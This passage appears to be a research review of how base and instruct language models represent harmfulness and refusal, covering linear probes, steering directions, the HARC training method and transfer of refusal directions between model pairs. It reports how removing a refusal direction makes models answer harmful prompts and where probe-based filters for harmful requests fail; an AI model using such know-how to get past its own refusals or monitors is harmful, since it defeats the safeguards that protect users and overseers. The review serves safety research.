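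Llorente-Saguer's later study offers a partial check. Both studies include a simpler score, the angle between a prompt's activation and the average benign one. On AdvBench against Alpaca, this score reached about 0.95 for the Qwen2.5 base model in the earlier study. It fell to 0.55 in the later one, where he stripped the punctuation and pooled the activations over all the tokens. Because he made both changes at once, the full stop may not account for the whole fall. Even so, a base-model advantage of 0.015 is too small to rely on when how the prompts are prepared can matter this much.

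### Larger models and reasoning models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses larger models and a much harder set of prompts. For each of four base models, it studies two successors, the developer's instruct model and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. Comparing the two helps show whether changes in the harm direction are specific to turning a model into an assistant.

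The training prompts came from XSTest, this time including its 200 unsafe prompts. Each type of safe prompt has unsafe counterparts with the same alarming words, so that "kill a Python process" is paired with killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt that it had not been trained on. He gave every model the raw text, averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, and applied the base model's probe to the successors without any adjustment. "Change" in this table is the AUROC on the successor minus the AUROC on the base model:

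| Base model | AUROC on base | Rotation, distilled | Change, distilled | Rotation, instruct | Change, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The harm direction rotated by 17° to 35°, and the probes worked about as well as before. The small changes in probe performance are more uncertain than they appear, because there are only 450 prompts and the test rounds share most of their training data. For the distilled 7B model, the results are compatible with a drop of 0.045 in probe performance.

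Tsatsos therefore repeated the test on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark with 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The changes there ranged from −0.015 to +0.042 for the distilled models and from +0.011 to +0.053 for the instruct models.

In every family, distillation rotated the direction at least as far as the developers' own post-training did, so a rotation of 30° is not evidence of safety training. To test whether distillation affects the harm direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Most came from arbitrary splits of the prompt types into two halves. The harm direction rotated slightly more than all the arbitrary-split directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The prompt-length direction rotated more than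 the harm direction in every family. Distillation seems to rotate many directions by about the same amount. He ran these controls only on the distilled models, so it is still unknown whether the developers' post-training affects the harm direction in particular.

Reinforcement learning produced almost no change. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos looked at checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these base models with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The base probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. He dropped these checkpoints from the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. They show that some additional training barely alters how a model represents a request, but they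 provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on safety data.

### Why a rotated direction can still work

Losing almost nothing after a 35° rotation may seem surprising, but simple geometry predicts it. Suppose the harmful and benign activations form two equally large round clouds whose means are three standard deviations apart. Call this distance d′. If one harmful and one benign prompt are drawn at random, their scores differ by 3 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2 because both scores vary. Tsatsos uses the resulting formula:

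AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For d′ = 3, this gives Φ(2.12) = 0.983.

If training turns the line between the two means by an angle θ and the probe keeps its old direction, the probe measures only the part of the gap along that direction, d′ cos θ. A round cloud is equally wide in every direction, so the spread of the scores stays the same. With d′ = 3 and a 35° rotation, the separation is 3 × 0.82 = 2.46.

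For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the probe catches a fraction Φ(d′ cos θ − 2.33) of harmful prompts.

| Rotation | Remaining separation | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.979 | 71% |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.959 | 55% |
| 73° | 0.88 | 0.732 | 7% |

AUROC changes little at small angles because the cosine falls slowly there, and because an AUROC near 1 moves only slightly even when separation changes noticeably. A 35° rotation lowers AUROC by only 0.024 but lowers the catch rate by 20 percentage points, so the angle may matter a good deal to someone running a filter, even if AUROC stays high.

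Real probes often do better than the angles predict. Tsatsos converted his AUROCs into separations and found that the base probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the distilled models' own probes achieved, compared with the predicted 82% to 86%. For the instruct models, some results were above the prediction and some were below it.

The model of round clouds fails for Gemma-3. The instruct model's own direction has an AUROC of 0.979, which corresponds to a separation of 2.88. If the clouds were round, the base direction, which is rotated 73° from the instruct direction, would have a separation of 0.84 and an AUROC of 0.72. Its measured AUROC was 0.922, a separation of 2.01, so it kept 70% of the separation instead of the predicted 29%.

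The likely reason is that the clouds aren't round. Suppose the spread is 1 along the instruct model's harm direction, but only a third of that in the direction towards which the base probe tilts. The probe still sees only 0.88 of the original gap of 3. However, it now points mostly where the prompts hardly vary, so the spread of its scores also shrinks:

√(0.29² × 1² + 0.96² × 0.33²) ≈ 0.43

The separation is then 0.88/0.43, or about 2.0, and the AUROC is 0.92. A probe can therefore keep most of its power at an angle of 73° if much of the rotation is into a direction with little noise.

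That explains the AUROC but not the catch rate. If the scores were normally distributed, a separation of 2.01 would catch about 37% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the base direction caught only 17.5%. The benign scores probably have a long tail, with a few prompts scoring so high that the threshold has to be set above most of the harmful ones.

The angle may also be misleading, because a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the angle between two directions. Tsatsos rescaled the coordinates before comparing directions. Without rescaling, the angle for the distilled 7B model varied from about 8° to 51° depending on which prompts he left out. Llorente-Saguer did not rescale, so a few large coordinates might account for much of the 73°. They can't explain the fall in the catch rate, because that measurement doesn't involve an angle.

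### What the words alone give away

A useful probe must outperform a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. Such a classifier typically counts the words in each prompt, gives more weight to rare words, and learns which words indicate a harmful request. It ignores word order beyond short phrases, so it can't distinguish who is doing what to whom.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that word counts alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, the same average that Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction reached on those two datasets. His headline result is therefore due in large part to how easy the two datasets are to tell apart, even with the full stops removed.

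Lee and colleagues took their own harmful and benign prompts from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, so that the two classes would be more alike in style. They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B, and fitted a new probe to each model at four depths. Their results and those from the other studies show how far the probes' advantage depends on the prompts:

| Harmful and benign prompts | Text alone | Probes on base models |
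|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.992 | 0.987–0.995 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.834–0.846 | 0.907–0.944 |
| XSTest, unsafe and safe | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| OR-Bench, toxic and alarming but benign | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |

On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, and did so in every test round of every family. This is the best evidence that base models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary, because the same alarming words appear in both the safe and the unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, with the same probes and no retraining, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20. The smallest margin, for Llama-3.1-8B, could be due to chance.

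Llorente-Saguer also used XSTest, but only its safe half, which he compared with harmful prompts from other datasets. His optimised direction averaged between 0.975 and 0.998 on these comparisons, well above Tsatsos's scores. The difference probably comes from the datasets rather than the models. A HarmBench prompt and a safe XSTest prompt have different authors and styles, so a probe can separate them without using the content of either request.

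The probes also misclassify some benign prompts as harmful, because they respond at least partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful. When applied to the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts.

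### Probes that fail on new prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained probes on the final-token activations of seven instruct models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign prompts came from Alpaca, and the malicious ones came from one of two other datasets. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught only 0.4% to 43.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% of those in HarmBench.

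Catching only 0.4% of harmful prompts means classifying nearly all of them as benign, which is worse than a probe that had learned nothing useful would normally do. One of the training datasets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would make this mistake. Consistent with this explanation, the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions had the worst results.

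To test for such patterns, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as malicious.

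These results seem hard to reconcile with Llorente-Saguer's direction, which he fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca but which still reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on HarmBench. The training data explains part of the difference. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts are both instructions, so a probe can't separate them by detecting questions. The choice of measure also matters. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. Unlike AUROC, this accuracy collapses if all the scores on a new dataset shift downwards, even when harmful prompts still score above benign ones.

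Tsatsos observed such a shift when a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Some of the failure on new datasets may therefore be due to calibration. Calibration is a less plausible explanation for the bomb-and-bread result, because the altered prompts kept the form of the training prompts.

Probes missed similar shares of harmful prompts before and after post-training. Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on three pairs of base and instruct models. Probes detected 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7% of the harmful prompts with the base models, and 34.2%, 41.7% and 43.4% with the instruct models. The scores may be similar only because both models in each pair represent the same sentence patterns.

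However, a model may have the information even when a probe fails to find it. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the instruct models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Word counts might do nearly as well on some of these datasets, and the researchers do not report the same test on the altered prompts. But the models evidently had enough information to classify the requests that the probes missed. The training prompts had given the probes an easier way to separate the classes, and the fitting procedure does not favour meaning over sentence structure.

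### What separability in a base model establishes

Probes on base models do considerably better than text-only classifiers on XSTest and PKU-SafeRLHF, which suggests that models learn to distinguish harmful requests at least partly before safety training. The OLMo 2 results are especially useful because the pre-training data are public. However, Lee and colleagues tested the finished base models, not checkpoints from before mid-training introduced instruction data.

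A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones doesn't show that a base model has a single concept of harm. The model might represent separately whether a request involves violence, whether the target is a person and whether the act is illegal, without combining them into an overall judgement. The probe could then use the researcher's labels to find a weighted sum of these features that separates the prompts. The labels also have limits. XSTest's, for example, record what a well-calibrated assistant should refuse, and a base model isn't trained to make that decision.

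Post-training may still increase separability that is already high in the base model. In all 12 of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, the instruct model's own probe scored 0.026 to 0.043 higher than the base model's. Both models received the instruct model's chat template, which only the instruct model had learned to use, and this may explain some of the gap. Tsatsos used no template and still found gains of 0.016 to 0.052 on XSTest when he trained a new probe on each instruct model. On OR-Bench, three of the four families gained between 0.031 and 0.113, and the mathematics model lost 0.012. Llorente-Saguer's scores were already too close to 1 to rise by this much.

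The gains may come partly from general fine-tuning, not only from safety data, because new probes on the distilled models also beat the base models' probes on XSTest, by up to 0.026. None of these studies changed a base model's activations to see whether its behaviour changed, so they can't show that a base model uses what the probes detect.

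## Recognising harm and refusing as two separate signals

Probes show that base models contain information about harm, but a model must also act on that information to refuse a request. Safety training could therefore change how the network recognises a harmful request, or how recognition leads to a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recommends more or better safety data when recognition fails, and a repair to the later step when the failure is in how recognition leads to refusal. The researchers tried to tell the two failures apart with a probe, but withdrew the result.

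### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two signals in the instruct versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last template marker before the reply. Both positions can reflect the whole request, but the researchers suspected that they had different roles, because the models' refusals depended partly on the template markers between the two positions.

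Requests that a model handles correctly can't distinguish the two signals, because the harmful requests are also the ones it refuses. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined the model's mistakes. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average each mistake resembled more:

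score = cos(activation, refused harmful mean) − cos(activation, accepted harmless mean)

An activation with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, scores 0.3 and falls on the refused-harmful side. On average, the mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Mistake | At the request's last token | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
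| Harmless request, refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The activations at the request's last token thus mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the marker mostly reflected what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, the pattern at the marker appeared only in the later layers.

The result for harmful requests is less certain than it looks in the table. With the normal template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so most of the accepted requests used for the marker had to come from SORRY-Bench. For the other position, the researchers could more easily find accepted requests in the same datasets as the refused ones. Accepted and refused harmful requests might therefore have looked alike at that position because they shared a style.

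Zhao and colleagues also used the harm score at the request's last token, averaged over all layers, to classify individual requests. Here, all the accepted harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench:

| Model | Refused harmless requests classified as harmless | Accepted harmful requests classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

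In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model accepted did not register as harmful, so the model may have failed to recognise them. Over-refusal is stronger evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate signals, because when all three models refused harmless requests, they had usually registered them as harmless.

### Steering the two signals in opposite directions

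Zhao and colleagues used the difference in means at each position to compute a harmfulness direction from the request's last token and a refusal direction from the marker. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two averaged only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. At the best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

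To separate recognising harm from refusing, the researchers needed a task in which more harm should lead to less refusal. They added a question to each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a refusing word. A direction that represents harm should change that answer to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusing words should leave it at "No".

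Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests increasingly changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen2 and Llama 3, though they had to vary the wording of the question between models because the models sometimes ignored it.

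The effect also depended on the kind of harm. When Qwen2 was given requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting the harmfulness direction computed from that category produced a "No" every time at the best layer. The direction computed from political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and the average direction across all categories 52%. The refusal directions for different categories were much more alike than the harmfulness directions. Qwen2 therefore seems to have several related harm signals that lead to a common refusal signal.

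The main comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the markers just before the model's answer. Making refusal words more likely at that point would favour "No" however the model judged the request. When they applied the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens in Qwen2, it had almost no effect. The harmfulness direction did change the model's judgement when applied to those tokens, so the fairer comparison still supports their conclusion.

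The harmfulness signal also largely survived further training that made the models comply with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruct models, so their results don't show whether a base model already has both signals, only the harmfulness signal, or neither.

### The early two-part account

Zhou and colleagues had already compared base and aligned models in 2024, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon). For each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the last token's activation, one linear and the other a neural network with 100 neurons. The harmful prompts came from the AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT datasets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. They sampled 500 prompts and held out 30% for testing.

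Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. In Llama 2 7B, the refusing and agreeing words that only aligned models produced first appeared at about layers 16 to 24 of 32. Zhou and colleagues therefore inferred that alignment adds the connection in the middle layers.

They also measured how consistently a model's middle layers produced the same few words for different harmful prompts. Across seven aligned models, the more consistent ones tended to give fewer harmful answers. The correlation was −0.81 for prompts designed to get around refusals and −0.52 for direct requests. With only seven models, the second correlation could easily be due to chance.

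Later probe results, especially those on XSTest, support the first half of this account, but they support only weaker claims about what the base model recognises. Near-chance accuracy before the first layer shows that the final token alone didn't reveal whether a prompt was harmful. The probes could still have relied on vocabulary and style in the rest of the prompt, because attention can carry that information to the final token within a layer or two. The harmful prompts came from benchmarks and the normal ones from chatbots, so the two sets may have been easy to distinguish by their words, as AdvBench and Alpaca are.

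Zhao and colleagues' results also make it less clear what the classifiers detected in the aligned models. In the chat format, the last token is a template marker, and activations there tend to reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A classifier that reads a middle or late layer at that position may therefore detect the model's decision about refusing rather than its recognition of harm.

### Where harm information enters and refusal begins

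Zhou and colleagues inferred the connection between harm and refusal from words that appeared in the middle layers. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately, in 18 matched pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Probes trained on attention outputs distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than probes trained on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. Post-training did not consistently raise the AUROC for either type of probe. The small gains in earlier probe studies were measured on the accumulated residual stream, not on separate outputs averaged over all layers.

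To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream at each point into next-token probabilities, much as Zhou and colleagues had, and compared words that typically begin a refusal with words that begin a compliant answer:

refusal evidence = log(probability of refusing words / probability of complying words)

The change in this number across an MLP shows how much the MLP pushes the model towards refusing. Suppose an MLP raises it from 1 to 4 for a harmful prompt and from 1 to 1.5 for a harmless one. The increases are 3 and 0.5, so the MLP writes 2.5 more units of refusal evidence for the harmful prompt. Adding these differences over all layers gives the model's total.

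Post-training raised the total refusal evidence from the MLPs in all 18 pairs of base and instruct models, and the total from attention in 12. The MLPs also promoted refusing words more selectively. Before post-training, they promoted these words about as strongly as comparable sets of control words (a ratio of 1.10), but afterwards the ratio was 4.20. The final quarter of the network contributed 23% of the positive MLP refusal evidence in the median base model and 64% in the median instruct model.

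These comparisons gave the chat template only to the instruct models. For six pairs, Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with identical plain text ending in "Assistant response:", and measured both models at the final colon:

| Pair | MLP total, base | MLP total, instruct | Final-quarter share, base | Final-quarter share, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
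| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The total push towards refusal increased in every pair, but the share from the final quarter of layers increased in only two. The shift towards late layers may therefore depend largely on the chat format, while the increase in the total does not.

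The scale is logarithmic, so these totals represent large differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's MLPs raised the odds of a refusing word about three times as much for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, and the instruct model's MLPs nearly 500 times as much. Five of the six base models had positive totals, so they already had some connection between harm and refusal when the text called for an assistant's answer. This revises Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that base models have no such connection. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest total of the six base models, which may reflect the instruction data in its pre-training.

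Weng and colleagues also tested whether attention affects refusal through later MLPs. They copied selected attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the processing of a matched harmless prompt. In the instruct version of Qwen3-8B, this increased refusals from 11 to 39 out of 100. When they also restored selected later MLP outputs to their original values, refusals fell to 14. In Gemma-4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 with the copying alone and fell to 16 with the restoration. Copying the attention outputs did not increase refusals in Qwen3.5-9B.

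On separate prompts for three models, restoring the MLP outputs removed 27% to 83% of the swap's effect on refusal evidence. Restoring attention outputs in the same layers removed at most 19%. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also removed 30% of the effect in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Gemma-4-12B when the attention outputs came from a harmful prompt. Refusal therefore doesn't depend on one small set of MLPs. All these interventions used instruct models, so they are evidence for a path from attention to refusal after post-training but don't show how much of that path existed before it.

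### Training the two signals to act together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), tried to strengthen the connection directly. They started with the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and extracted the two directions at the same token positions as Zhao and colleagues.

The angle between the harm and refusal directions varied by layer. In Llama, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. At layer 27, some disguised harmful requests that the model answered had a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, as the two-part account predicts. But the model also answered another kind that had a weak harm signal and an active refusal signal, so a refusal signal at the end of the prompt is not always enough to produce a refusal.

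HARC trains the model to activate both directions for harmful prompts. If p is the cosine between an activation and a direction, and m is the minimum that training aims for, the penalty for a harmful prompt is:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

In an invented case with m = 0.5, a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 give a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training raises the refusal score. For harmless prompts, training penalises any positive score. The method applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the harm signal sometimes appears only once the model starts answering. It also trains the model on example refusals and penalises changes to its answers to harmless prompts.

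| Model | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts, Llama | Safe XSTest prompts refused, Llama | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts, Qwen | Safe XSTest prompts refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| After SFT on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| After HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal, while SFT reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because SFT also lacked the penalty for changing harmless answers. The coupling penalty adds its two parts together, so training raises the harm and refusal scores on the same prompts, but nothing in the formula makes refusal depend on harm. The harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the trained layers and later layers.

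The method depends on a harm signal that the model already has. It helped least with harmful requests disguised as programming tasks, which barely activated either direction. In Llama, the rate of harmful answers to these requests fell only from 35% to 29%. Further fine-tuning can also undo the method's effect. HARC shows that training can strengthen a model's use of an existing signal, but it doesn't show that developers' ordinary safety training works this way.

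### Whether the separation is an artefact

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, so the low cosine between the directions may reflect the tokens' positions rather than two separate concepts. Suppose an activation has four numbers, and a harmful request adds (3, 1, 0, 0) at its last word and (0, 0, 2, 2) at the template marker. These directions are at right angles, although both carry the same information. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer's two readings of the same instruct models gave directions about 73° apart, and both detected harm.

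There is also reason to expect low cosines at the marker in particular, because activations vary in fewer dimensions there than within the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively vary in at different positions. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, but the estimate was between 9 and 15 at the marker before the reply in four instruct models. It was above 33 at positions within the request in the three models with reported figures. A direction for the request's content and a direction for the decision therefore occupy different parts of the space, and Reblitz-Richardson describes their separation as "architecturally favored".

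This objection weakens the evidence from cosines, but it doesn't explain why the model's mistakes fell on different sides at the two positions. If both positions carried the same information, a harmless request that the model refused should have fallen on the same side at both. The objection also doesn't explain the steering results when both directions were applied to the same tokens. Zhao and colleagues also tested the positions just before and between their original two. Both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the request's last token.

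Chua and colleagues also extracted harm and refusal directions from the reply. At layer 27 of Llama, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly at right angles. If position alone explained the separation, all four directions would have differed from one another. However, layer 27 was one of the layers where the pattern was clearest, and at layer 12 all four directions had merged.

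Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for refusal and moral judgement at the same marker, which avoided the problem of different positions. The cosine between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. In so few dimensions, unrelated directions can reach 0.4 or 0.5 by chance, so the test found no relation but could have missed a moderate one.

Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the moral information in OLMo-3 between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal as much as swapping a wider range of moral information, while the model's moral judgements kept changing as the swap grew wider. Refusal in this model therefore seems to use a narrow harm signal, although about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral information. In Llama, refusal also responded to the broader moral information, so how recognising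 harm relates to refusing may differ between model families.

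## Moving the refusal direction between base and instruct models

Most of the evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals comes from instruct models, so it doesn't show whether the refusal signal exists before post-training. Researchers have tested this by taking the refusal direction from one model in a matched pair and using it in the other. They transfer it either forward, from base to instruct (as with the probes), or backward, from instruct to base.

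The results seem to contradict each other. Arditi and colleagues found the instruct model's refusal direction in base models and concluded that safety training reuses it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that this direction controls refusal in two base models (*Base LLMs refuse too*, 2024). But Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction is very different from the instruct model's and mostly doesn't work in the instruct model.

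### The instruct direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues took four matched pairs of base and instruct models and ran samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions through both models in each pair. They added a line break after each instruction and recorded the activations there. Only the instruct model received the part of its chat template that comes before an instruction. They computed the cosine similarity between each activation and the refusal direction they had found in the instruct model. In both models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones.

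This experiment shows that the direction is present in base models, but it may not be specific to refusal. Arditi and colleagues chose it for its effect on refusal but acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. A base model that recognises harm but has no tendency to refuse would give the same result. A base model that only picks up differences in wording might also do so, because the harmful instructions came from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar datasets, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. Even random directions partly separated AdvBench from Alpaca in Llorente-Saguer's models.

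Arditi and colleagues also assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues found that they often do if the prompt is laid out as a conversation, with a user's request and a space for an assistant's reply. They tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

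These rates depend heavily on the prompt. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the chat template. In a follow-up test reported in the comments on the post, Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain conversation format. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, though it often just said it was unable to help.

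*SafeEvo* (2026) reports a similar range for other base models, which refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. It also isolates subnetworks with less than 1% of each base model's parameters that refused every harmful query in a new test set. A subnetwork that refused every query, harmful or not, would get the same score, so this result is good evidence that base models can produce refusals but weaker evidence that harm triggers them.

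Kissane and colleagues investigated whether base and chat models refuse in the same way by computing a refusal direction from each model in a pair and testing each one in the base model. Adding either direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and also made them refuse harmless requests. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the chat model's direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The removal is better evidence of reuse because it shows that the base model's own refusals depended on the direction, while adding a direction shows only that the base model responds to it.

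The results differed for LLaMA 1, whose base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Adding the directions produced more refusals, but removing them had little effect. In Vicuna, the chat model trained from LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction reduced refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Vicuna's refusals contained long, moralistic explanations, while the base model's were short and blunt. With its own direction added, the base model often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it.

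LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three whose pre-training text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The other two base models may have learned assistant-style refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web, and Qwen's pre-training may also have included instruction data. If so, each base model might share a refusal direction with its chat version because both learned from the output of earlier assistants. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could explain the difference just as well. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations.

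### The base direction in instruct models

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's instruct version of it, and an SFT version that the Allen Institute trained from the same base model for its Tülu 3 project. They computed the difference in means for each model from 128 AdvBench and 128 Alpaca prompts. Like Arditi and colleagues, they considered every layer and token position and kept the most effective direction.

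The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from the SFT and instruct models. Du and colleagues then tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They removed a direction while the model processed harmful prompts, to see whether refusals fell, and added it for harmless prompts, to see whether refusals rose:

| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful prompts refused (direction removed) | Harmless prompts refused (direction added) |
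|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No change | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No change | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction reduced them only to 95%. Adding its own direction made the instruct model refuse every harmless prompt, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer, from base to instruct, is limited.

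But the base direction also did little in the base model. Removing it lowered refusals from 21% to 17%, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts. The procedure may have failed to find a good refusal direction because the model seldom refuses. Arditi and colleagues checked each candidate direction on 32 harmful prompts. A model that refuses 21% of the time would refuse about seven of these, so the check could hardly distinguish a direction that controls refusal from one that doesn't. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports a similar problem in OLMo's base checkpoint, where refusals were rare and removing the estimated direction hardly changed them.

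The scoring adds to the difficulty because stock phrases are an unreliable sign of refusal in a base model. Du and colleagues' list includes "I don't" and "I am not", which could also begin a story.

### Results that don't fit the summary

"Limited forward transfer" describes the instruct version of Llama well but some of the other results poorly. In the SFT model, adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 85%, a higher rate than the 59% the same addition produced in the base model.

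Du and colleagues call this case abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model was more inclined to refuse and therefore easier to push into refusing, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the instruct model. Their experiment can't test whether DPO had this effect, because the instruct model wasn't trained from this SFT model. Meta and the Allen Institute started from the same base model but used their own data, so the two models differ in much more than DPO.

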